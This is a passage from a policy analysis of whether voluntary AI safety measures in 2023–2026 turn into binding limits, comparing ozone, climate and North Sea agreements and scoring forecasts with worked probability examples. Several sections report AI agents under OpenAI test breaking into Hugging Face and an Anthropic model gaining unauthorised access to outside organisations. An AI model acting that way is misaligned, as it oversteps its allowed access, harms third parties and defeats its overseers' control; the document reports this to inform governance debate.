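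It was also too early for a modest slowdown to show in the time horizons. About ten weeks passed between Amodei's essay and METR's second report. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow by about 55% in that period, or by about 24% if every company had halved its pace on the day of the essay. Those two growth rates would be hard to tell apart with only a few new models to test, and companies had probably begun work on several of those models before September. After a year the difference would be obvious, since time horizons would grow tenfold at the faster pace and only about threefold at the slower one.

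### Why release dates can mislead

A release date shows when customers got a model, but the danger from AGI depends more on when a developer builds it. Suppose a company finishes a model in March and holds it back until September, but its researchers use it in the meantime to build the next one. The next model still arrives on time, and might even arrive early because chips that would have served customers are free for research. A promise covering only deployment therefore does little about recursive self-improvement, which is why the word "develop" in the Seoul clause matters so much.

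Conversely, frequent releases can make a company's progress look faster than it is. A company that launches four slightly improved models in two months may be making less progress than one that launches a single much better model. Some new models are mainly cheaper to run. Google's rapid releases are therefore weak evidence that it was speeding up, though they are hard to describe as restraint.

Delays can also have ordinary causes, such as a failed training run. When a company restricts access to a model because it might help hackers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in the spring, that doesn't show outsiders whether the company also delayed training its next model.

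The most convincing evidence of a slowdown would start with an outside evaluator recording, before any pause, which training runs a company intended to start, when, and with how much computing power. If the company then put off a run that it had the chips and money for, the evaluator could show that the company had done less than it otherwise would have. Evidence that the computing power sat idle or was used for safety research would help, because a company that postpones one large run may use the same resources for ten smaller ones. Evaluators would also need to test the company's best models, including unreleased ones, and find that they were improving more slowly than before.

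Evidence of coordination would also have to show that several companies held back because of one another. Internal documents might show this, for example if each company made its delay depend on reports about the others.

Embedded evaluators could collect much of this, which makes Anthropic's one unilateral commitment more useful than it first appears. But after METR's work at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of the assessment, saying it could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, because details of how AI accelerates research would help rivals do the same. However, rivals are also the people who most need convincing that Anthropic has slowed down. One solution would be for the same evaluators to work inside several companies and tell each one only whether the others had kept to their plans.

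## Ask whether soft measures become binding limits

Soft measures on AI have helped produce laws in Europe, California and New York. These laws make developers publish safety plans, manage risks or report incidents, but none of them limits how capable a model may be. The closest thing to a binding limit is the European Commission's power to take a dangerous model off the European market, and there is no sign that it had used this power by early December 2026. American senators discussed a similar power after OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, but Congress passed no such law.

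### Steps or substitutes

Some people expect soft agreements to become binding over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how this might happen. Companies that have to tell a government about a large training run might later have to show that it is safe, and eventually get permission for it. Regulators might start using safety institutes' tests to decide what companies can release. The network of institutes and the summits might grow into an international agency with inspectors, like the one for nuclear energy. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, but he thinks the existing bodies will create pressure to close loopholes and stop countries from free-riding.

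Soft measures could become binding limits in several ways. Governments that have tested the same models have fewer facts to argue about. Lawmakers can copy voluntary standards into law, which saves them a lot of time. Officials who meet every year also learn what the other side will accept.

The opposing view is that soft measures replace hard ones. A government under pressure to act can point to a company's promise, and voters who see some action may turn to other problems. Companies therefore have a reason to offer promises when a strict law looks likely. Soft measures can also remove hard ones through pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. If Congress replaced California's compulsory rules with voluntary national standards, developers would have fewer legal duties.

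A soft measure can delay a binding law and still make one more likely later. To use invented figures, suppose a legislature has a 30% chance of passing a strict law in any given year. A voluntary accord halves this year's chance because the pressure on lawmakers drops, but raises next year's to 50% because they can copy its standards. The accord then cuts the chance of a strict law within one year from 30% to 15%, but raises the chance within two years from 51% to about 58%. If soft measures work this way, someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to dislike them than someone who thinks there is plenty of time.

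Governments can also remove requirements. In January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order that had required American developers to report their largest training runs.

### Ozone, climate and the North Sea

Environmental agreements make a useful test because several of them began soft and their results are now known.

In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer. They promised to do research and exchange information, but not to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Because they could not agree on limits, they scheduled more talks and aimed for a protocol in 1987. Two months after Vienna, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of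 the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, they agreed to end that use by 2000.

This is the best case for the step view, since countries went from a treaty without limits to one with deep cuts in only thirty months. But Montreal had unusual advantages. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans and wanted other countries to bear similar costs. American officials estimated that the cuts would benefit the country far more than they cost, even if it acted alone. The protocol also made staying out expensive by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join.

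Climate negotiators copied this model with much less success. In the 1992 UN climate convention, developed countries accepted only a loose aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave them binding targets, on average about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008–2012. This legal change fits the step view. But the United States never ratified the protocol, China and India had no targets under it, and Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving. The Paris Agreement of 2015 was softer. Each government must submit a plan but chooses its own target, and there is no penalty for missing it.

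Binding targets followed the 1992 climate convention within six years, so the convention doesn't seem to have failed by relieving pressure for them. The bigger problem was cost. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound developed countries but not developing ones. Some senators now make a similar argument about AI and China.

The North Sea is a more surprising case. Coastal states had signed binding conventions on marine pollution in 1972 and 1974, but made slow progress under them. Their ministers began holding separate conferences in 1984. In London in 1987, they made a non-binding pledge to roughly halve the nutrients and dangerous substances reaching vulnerable parts of the sea between 1985 and 1995.

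A case study in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) found that these declarations achieved more than the binding conventions had. Ministers were willing to promise more when missing a target would not break the law, and regular progress reports showed which countries were behind. Binding rules came afterwards, when the European Community passed laws on sewage and farm nitrates in 1991 and governments signed a stronger convention for the north-east Atlantic in 1992. Many countries met the phosphorus target, helped by better sewage treatment and phosphate-free detergents, but most missed the target for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms.

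The North Sea case suggests that non-binding agreements can also restrain behavior. A soft agreement on AI could work the same way if it had a numerical target, a deadline and published comparisons, none of which the AI summits have produced.

### Which conditions AI shares

Three cases can't show which condition mattered most, but they suggest what to look for.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | North Sea | AI in late 2026 |
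|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dated target | Talks aimed for a protocol in 1987 | Binding targets only under Kyoto | Halve pollution by 1995 | None, and governments never produced the Seoul thresholds |
| An affordable substitute | Expected within years | Not in the 1990s | For detergents, but not for fertiliser | None for a more capable model |
| A leading state in favour | The United States | Not the United States | Several coastal states, though Britain resisted | Not the United States |
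| Few producers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A way to press outsiders | Trade restrictions | None of any strength | European law, for members | Control of advanced chips |

AI does well on the last two conditions. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that governments control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. He proposes letting countries import the most advanced chips only if they regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard, a rule much like Montreal's trade restrictions. He accepts that the plan is less attractive if better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Yudkowsky expected such improvements when he argued that a coalition could only buy time.

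The lack of a substitute is probably the largest obstacle. A manufacturer could replace CFCs and still sell refrigerators, but a weaker model is no substitute for a company that wants to own the most capable one in the world. The United States also has less reason to lead than it did on ozone. It acted on CFCs because it expected to gain even if other countries did nothing, whereas its current government thinks that China would get ahead if the United States alone slowed AI development.

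### What the laws on AI require

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025 it has placed extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission says these companies must tell it when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the serious risks the model poses to society. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of their annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

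Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. This power seriously challenges the claim that no binding limit exists. The claim still holds only because the Act does not define which capabilities are too dangerous, so officials would have to decide case by case. If they withdrew a model because nobody could make it safe, and the courts agreed, Europe would have a binding limit for that model, though its developer could still use it elsewhere. The Act also bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but those bans do not limit how capable a model may be.

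The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is the best evidence for the step view. Companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter commits them to write a safety framework, define levels of risk, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. That is close to what companies had promised at Seoul fourteen months earlier, but a regulator now oversees it. Companies still define their own levels of risk, so the code keeps the main weakness of the Seoul promise. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed, although Meta refused in 2025.

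Enforcement may also be understaffed. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but each company still writes its own framework. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented it. Such a law may even encourage companies to promise less, for the same reason that North Sea ministers promised more when they faced no legal penalty.

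New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements are much like those of California's law, and it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Both states came close to enacting a stronger law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The governor vetoed it, and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but the governor negotiated changes that removed it. Disclosure rules took the place of a limit in both states, which gives the substitute view some support. But in California the veto came first, so the weaker law didn't cause the stronger one to fail. The two votes are also mild evidence against claim B, that governments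 will not agree on binding limits in time, because both legislatures passed one.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first international treaty on the subject. It requires governments to assess and manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, but they don't have to impose one. The treaty largely exempts national security, where a race between states would matter most.

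| Law | Status in late 2026 | Link to voluntary frameworks | Does it cap anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; the code is optional | The code turns company frameworks and the Seoul promise into a way to comply | No fixed cap, but the Commission can withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Makes companies publish and follow their own frameworks | No |
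| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024; binds only states that ratify it | Draws mainly on human rights law | No |

China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. These rules mainly control what content the services can produce, and they do not limit how capable the services can be.

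### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It was a public, serious incident and clearly the work of AI, so it was a fair test of claim D, Soares's view that warning incidents would change little.

The EU's AI Office responded by sending AI companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned OpenAI about the break-in and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient.

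A legal measure took over here after a soft one fell short. But the EU had scheduled those legal powers in 2024, so they were not a response to the incident. Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers these cases (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, while OpenAI's agents were in an internal test.

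The incident prompted many proposals in Washington. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, lists three from the Senate in mid-September, including a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders. The ban would most clearly have been a binding limit, but senators said that none of the three was advancing.

A more likely route to binding limits was a draft bill that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, though companies could challenge a decision in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said the committee could not act before the election (Everett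 and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Democrats then tried a shortcut. On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI Risk Management and Security Act at once. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives its main terms:

- A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
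- Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.
- They would report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

The bill mostly covered testing and reporting, so it was not a binding limit on its face. It could have led to one if the board had set a standard that some model could not meet.

Cruz objected, which was enough to stop it. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much power, that federal rules must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and that America was in a race with China. Yudkowsky had feared roughly this reaction in 2021, when he imagined officials using the danger as a reason to race.

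The objection is weak evidence about what the Senate wanted. Warner used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), so even a bill with 90 supporters could have failed in the same way. The stalled negotiations are better evidence for claim D, because the senators involved said they wanted a law and had the power to bring one to a vote in committee.

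The clearest example of a soft measure relieving pressure came the same day. After the companies agreed their accord at the White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation. Johnson had shown little interest in regulating AI anyway, so the accord may only have given him a convenient answer, but his response is the kind that the substitute view predicts.

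### The price of a federal law

Pre-emption has come up in nearly every serious federal proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June, a month before the break-in. The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft would also override state AI laws. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

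Whether such a trade would weaken the rules depends on what Congress offers in return. The California and New York laws mostly require disclosure, so a federal power to block dangerous models would be stricter than the laws it replaced, while voluntary federal standards would be weaker.

Anthropic's proposal falls in between. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would need no licence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

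The two drafts differ in who has to go to court. The senators' version would let officials block a model, and the company could then sue. Anthropic's would require officials to persuade a judge first, and the company could probably keep selling the model in the meantime. Experts still disagree about the danger of losing control of AI, so proof of "imminent" risk might come too late. Still, few people in 2022 would have predicted that a leading developer would ask Congress for a law allowing the government to stop its products.

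### The elections and the lawsuit

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. It also found that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. So the result is better evidence that a law could pass in 2027 than that the break-in changed how people voted.

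On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported the state's claim that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A lawsuit can restrain a developer if the likely damages exceed what the developer gains by moving fast, and a court may order a company to change its practices. But a lawsuit can take years, and it begins after the harm. California also sued under existing laws, so the suit shows that officials took the incident seriously, but not that they would accept a new limit.

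Company behaviour is harder to reconcile with claim D. OpenAI paused one Astra model and withheld another, both within three months of the break-in. The company cited its own test results, but the break-in may well have led it to judge them more strictly. If internal documents showed that it did, the break-in would have caused a real but short delay.

Less than five months had passed by early December, a short time for a legislature. Governments took 28 months to go from the first report of the Antarctic ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol. At that pace, a binding limit on AI would arrive in November 2028. Anyone who expects AGI before then would consider that too late, even if the law were good.

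## Turn the evidence into a score

The record since 2023 should make anyone much less confident that governments would ignore the danger from AI. It should have a much smaller effect on confidence that they will impose binding limits on developers in time, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that confidence should rise or fall. Most of the disagreement is about one number, which a worked example can isolate.

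### Two early scorings

In November 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that events had refuted what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the belief that society would notice the danger from AI too late or do little about it. He found this belief in Hobbhahn's story, where the public quickly forgets deadly AI incidents, and in Yudkowsky's older picture of a small team building AGI in a basement. As evidence against it, he cited Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit, a congressional hearing, and a warning about extinction signed by many leading AI scientists. All of this had happened while AI was doing little harm and had barely affected the economy, so Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI grew more powerful.

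He also forecast a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. For example, a developer might have to test a model in a realistic simulation, or question many slightly altered copies in the hope that one would expose the others. He did not claim that such tests would always work, and he worried more about badly designed rules than about having no rules.

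This is a good test of claim A, that governments won't take the danger seriously in time, but it barely tests claim B, that they won't agree on binding limits. A duty to test is not a binding limit, so Barnett and someone who expects no binding limits could both be right.

Some readers replied that these policies existed because people worried about AI had worked hard for them, so the lesson was to keep working. Another reader pointed out that China, where such worries had less influence, had still regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, though mostly for other reasons. The same reader accepted that worries about catastrophe had shaped key parts of Biden's order.

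Another critic found the year's events only slightly encouraging, because nobody understood AI well enough to predict what a powerful system would do. Only a complete stop, or something close to it, would make this critic much less alarmed. Barnett and the critic agreed about what governments had done, but disagreed about how hard it is to make AI safe, and therefore about how much governments still had to do. Barnett acknowledged that many of his disagreements about policy came from different views of how hard AI safety is.

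Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Barnett's forecast of stricter rules fits better with the laws that Europe, California and New York have passed since he wrote. His argument that people would pay attention has held up well, but the rules have not tightened steadily, at least in Washington.

In January 2024, MIRI wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had expected. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had opened a Senate forum by asking everyone how likely they thought doomsday was, a level of interest MIRI said it would not have predicted at the start of 2023. Yet MIRI thought the situation looked only "a little less bleak" than a year before, and policy work still seemed "very unlikely to save us".

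MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities partly because it had lost hope in a technical solution, so the change of strategy makes its new confidence in governments look larger than it was. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, described the organisation as more hopeful "(relatively speaking)" about international agreements to halt frontier development. Someone can more than double their estimate of the chance of a worldwide halt, from 2% to 5%, and still expect failure.

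### A worked example

Suppose that in early 2023 someone considers three possibilities: governments will ignore the risk, talk about it without binding anyone, or bind developers in time. The person gives each possibility a prior, its probability before the evidence arrives. The evidence by late 2026 is plenty of soft cooperation but no binding limit. Each possibility also has a likelihood, which is how probable that evidence would be if the possibility were true. All the numbers here are invented.

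| Possibility | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments ignore the risk | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| They talk but do not bind | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| They bind in time | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The posterior is the probability after taking the evidence into account. To get it, the person multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each result by the sum of all three, here 0.40.

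The chance that governments ignore the risk falls from 40% to 5%. But the chance that they set binding limits on AI in time also falls, from 20% to 15%, even though the news since 2023 has been full of cooperation. The combined chance of the two bad outcomes therefore rises from 80% to 85%. Someone who was badly wrong to expect governments to ignore AI can still end up slightly more confident that they won't limit it in time.

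If the likelihood for binding in time is 0.6 instead of 0.3 and everything else stays the same, its posterior rises to about 0.26, which is higher than the prior. The posterior exceeds the prior whenever this likelihood is above 0.425, the average likelihood of the other two possibilities, weighted by their priors. Even a likelihood of 1 would raise the posterior only to 0.37, because we would also expect talk without limits if governments never bind anyone.

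### The number people disagree about

Optimists and pessimists can agree on every event since Bletchley and still disagree about that likelihood. We can work out what it depends on, even though we can't look it up.

The likelihood depends partly on how much time governments have. Suppose a limit must arrive by the end of 2028 to be useful and that, if governments adopt a binding limit in time, it is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2024 to 2028. Three of those five years have nearly gone, so there was a 40% chance of having no limit yet. If there was also an 80% chance of seeing this much soft cooperation in the meantime, the likelihood is 0.32. If governments have until the end of 2035 instead, nine of the twelve years remain and the likelihood is 0.6. These are close to the two values in the example, so people who argue about the summits may really be disagreeing about when AGI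 will arrive. Someone who expects it soon should probably also start with a lower prior, since governments would have less time to act.

The likelihood also depends on whether soft measures, such as talks and voluntary promises, tend to become law. Someone who thinks they do would expect them to come before a limit and would choose a higher likelihood, while someone who thinks promises replace laws would choose a lower one.

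Two people can agree on the likelihoods and still move in opposite directions. Suppose both put the likelihood for binding in time at 0.45 and use the table's figures for the other two. A pessimist starts with a 60% chance that governments ignore the risk, 35% that they only talk, and 5% that they bind in time. An optimist starts with 10%, 30% and 60%. The update raises the pessimist's belief in a timely limit from 5% to about 7% and lowers the optimist's from 60% to about 52%. The pessimist mostly expected governments to do nothing, so the summits were better than expected, while the optimist mostly expected a limit and didn't get one. This may be part of why MIRI became a little more hopeful while people who had expected more from the summits were disappointed.

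### How much "not yet" counts

About three years passed between the Bletchley summit and December 2026. If the chance of a binding limit were 10% a year, the probability of three years without one would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. At 40% a year, it would be 0.22. The lack of a limit is therefore some evidence for the lower rate, but it would not be very surprising under the higher one.

Someone who thought these two rates equally likely in 2023 should now, after three years without a limit, give the lower rate about 77% and the higher one about 23%. Their average chance of a limit in the coming year falls from 25% to about 17%. The chance of one is 29% within two years and about 53% within five. Whether the three years without a limit should alarm them depends on how long they think remains before AGI.

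The evidence also grows stronger with each year that passes without a limit. Three such years are about 3.4 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one, and ten would be nearly 58 times as probable.

This calculation assumes that the chance stays the same every year, which is rarely true in politics. Someone who thinks governments act only after AI has done visible harm might start counting in July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if the chance of a limit were 40% a year, the chance of seeing none in the first five months would be about 81%. That position is reasonable if the person names a starting point and keeps to it, because if they started again after every incident, no delay would ever count against their view.

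### Scoring a dated forecast

The Brier score measures how accurate a probability forecast was. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Some people use a version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles these figures.

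A good example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, which had a deadline of 1 January 2026. It would resolve as "yes" only if Congress enacted binding requirements aimed specifically at AI. Executive orders, research funding and voluntary guidelines did not count. Congress passed no such law, so the crowd's final forecast of 1% scored 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09, and a forecast of 90% would have scored 0.81.

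The crowd's score is less impressive than it looks, because 1% was its last forecast before the question closed, when Congress had little time left. A forecast from a year earlier would have been a harder test. The question also provides little evidence about claim B, since a law that only required developers to meet transparency standards could have resolved it as "yes".

Forecasters get the best Brier score on average by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 on average, while 0% scores 0.10 and 30% scores 0.13 (lower is better). Unlikely events sometimes happen, so it takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck.

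Barnett's forecast is harder to score because he gave a range. A forecast of 60% would score 0.16 if the rules arrive before 2035 and 0.36 if they don't. For 90%, the scores would be 0.01 and 0.81. But he set out his conditions in a public question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. A question there about rules for uncovering AI deception before 2035 stood at 82%, according to a list beside Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*. The main question on that page was closer to claim B. It was about whether the United States would act to make it illegal for frontier companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities, and it resolved as "no".

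Small changes in a question's wording can make a large difference to the forecast. Forecasters gave only a 45% chance to Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*, which has the same 2035 deadline but requires accredited evaluators to test for global catastrophic risks. Someone could therefore quote the 82% or the 45%, depending on whether they wanted to show that forecasters do or don't expect strict rules.

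Yudkowsky and Soares gave no probabilities for claims A to D, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for the claims or show that they were well calibrated. The claims can still be right or wrong.

### What forecasters expected of a treaty

Metaculus has two public questions on a treaty between the United States and China that "controls or monitors" AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covers whether they will sign one. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers whether they will be party to one, which is harder because countries often sign treaties that they never ratify. Forecasters gave each outcome a 1% chance by the first deadline, at the start of 2025, and the second question resolved as "no". The later figures in the table come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

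| Event | Forecast before 2025 | Forecast in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign by 2030 | 35% | 26% |
| Both sign by 2035 | 58% | 40% |
| Both are party by 2030 | 20% | 16% |
| Both are party by 2035 | 30% | 25% |

Some of the fall is expected because less time remains. If the chance of signing is the same every year, a 58% chance over ten years becomes about 54% after one year without a treaty. The forecast for 2035 fell to 40%, so forecasters also seem to have become more pessimistic.

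These estimates are weak because only 22 to 26 people contributed to the 2025 figures. They also made their forecasts before the US-China dialogue and the companies' call for a slowdown in September 2026. A treaty that only monitored AI would count as "yes", so the chance of a treaty that caps AI should be lower.

Forecasters may also misjudge how much time governments have. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it did. If AGI arrives earlier than forecasters expect, a forecast of a treaty in 2035 could be correct and the treaty could still come too late.

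### Counting the same evidence twice

Summits, institutes and company promises count as separate reasons for hope only if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that governments will adopt binding limits in time and thinks each of three developments is twice as likely if they will as if they won't. If the three are independent, the odds double three times and the chance rises to 67%. If all three come from the same burst of concern in 2023, the odds should double only once, and the chance rises to 33%.

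The summits, institutes and company promises were closely connected. Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and companies made their safety promises at the next summit. We can avoid counting the same evidence twice by asking how surprising each development is to someone who already knows about the earlier ones. People who double-count usually list many encouraging events without mentioning that some caused others.

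The agreements between Trump and Xi are also partly evidence that relations were improving in general, so counting each as a new sign of concern about AI would exaggerate their importance. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the September summit that produced the AI incident channel also extended a trade truce and led to plans for better military crisis communication. Two months later, the same two leaders pledged to keep people in charge of military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that pledge will work.

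The dialogue itself may also be weak evidence about whether the US and China would accept limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends talks where the two sides share what they know about specific risks without negotiating. If they follow that advice, they could meet for years whether or not they would ever accept a limit.

Pessimists can make the same error by counting the American refusal in Paris, the renaming of the American safety institute and the end of Biden's executive order as three independent failures. All three followed from the 2024 election, so counting them separately makes one change of government look like a worldwide trend.

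### What advocates caused

If the question is whether governments will bind developers in time, a limit that campaigners won would refute claim B as fully as any other, because the pessimists were predicting the outcome in a world that already had campaigners.

It matters a lot to someone deciding what to do next. Barnett concluded that people worried about AI should put less effort into raising public awareness and more into getting good rules. But suppose the chance of a limit is 30% with public campaigning and 10% without it. Seeing governments respond while campaigners are active is evidence about the first figure, but much weaker evidence about the second. People who make this mistake talk about what will happen "by default" but cite only cases where advocates were campaigning.

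Betting markets can't easily settle this. Alexander explains that forecasting what will happen if a condition holds differs from forecasting what the condition will cause. For example, campaigners may be most active after a frightening incident, when governments would have acted anyway. A Manifold question on whether the AI safety community will achieve a major global slowdown by the end of 2027 has this problem. To count, the slowdown must be explicitly connected to safety concerns, but governments could share those concerns without having listened to the campaigners.

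Alexander describes researchers who study cause and effect with a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game and change one thing. Nobody can replay 2023 without the advocates, but comparing countries is a rough substitute. China's early rules suggest that governments would have regulated AI in some form without the advocates, but they don't show that governments would have tried to prevent a loss of control.

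### Moving the standard

Suppose a pessimist wrote in 2023 that no government would ever force a leading company to withdraw a model. The American order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 would have proved this wrong. If the pessimist then said that only a general cap counts, they would be changing the standard. An optimist would do the same by calling Biden's order proof of progress in 2023, then unimportant once Trump had revoked it. Both would be stating the deciding condition only after learning what happened.

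A strict standard is fair if someone states it early enough. MIRI wrote in 2024 that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would prevent disaster, which fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have also drafted an agreement in which the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research, with checks on compliance. Anyone can compare a future treaty with that draft. But this standard counts nearly every partial success as a failure, so it's worth recording separately how far governments got.

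Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) shows how to set a standard in advance. It covers binding federal rules for the most capable models and excludes voluntary frameworks, state laws and the June order to Anthropic. The market's period began four days after that order, so the exclusion came too late to be a prediction about the order but early enough to apply to later events. The market once stood at 35%, and one trader argued for about 15% to 18%. If no such rule takes effect by 31 December, a forecast of 35% will score about 0.12 and one of 17% about 0.03.

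### Scoring claims that nothing has tested

Metaculus asked forecasters for the chance of a US-China AI treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and the chance if it did neither. They gave 1% for the first case and 5% for the second. The first condition came true without a treaty, so that question resolved as "no". Metaculus annulled the other question because nobody could know what would have happened without a ban or forced sale.

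Claim C, that even a coalition of major governments could not stop someone else from building AGI, should also not be marked right or wrong until such a coalition has tried. Anyone who does mark it should name the coalition that tested it.

Claim D, that warning incidents won't lead to limits, has been partly tested. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious but injured nobody, so the response to it is weak evidence of how governments would react to mass deaths. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050, but no event has yet tested that forecast.
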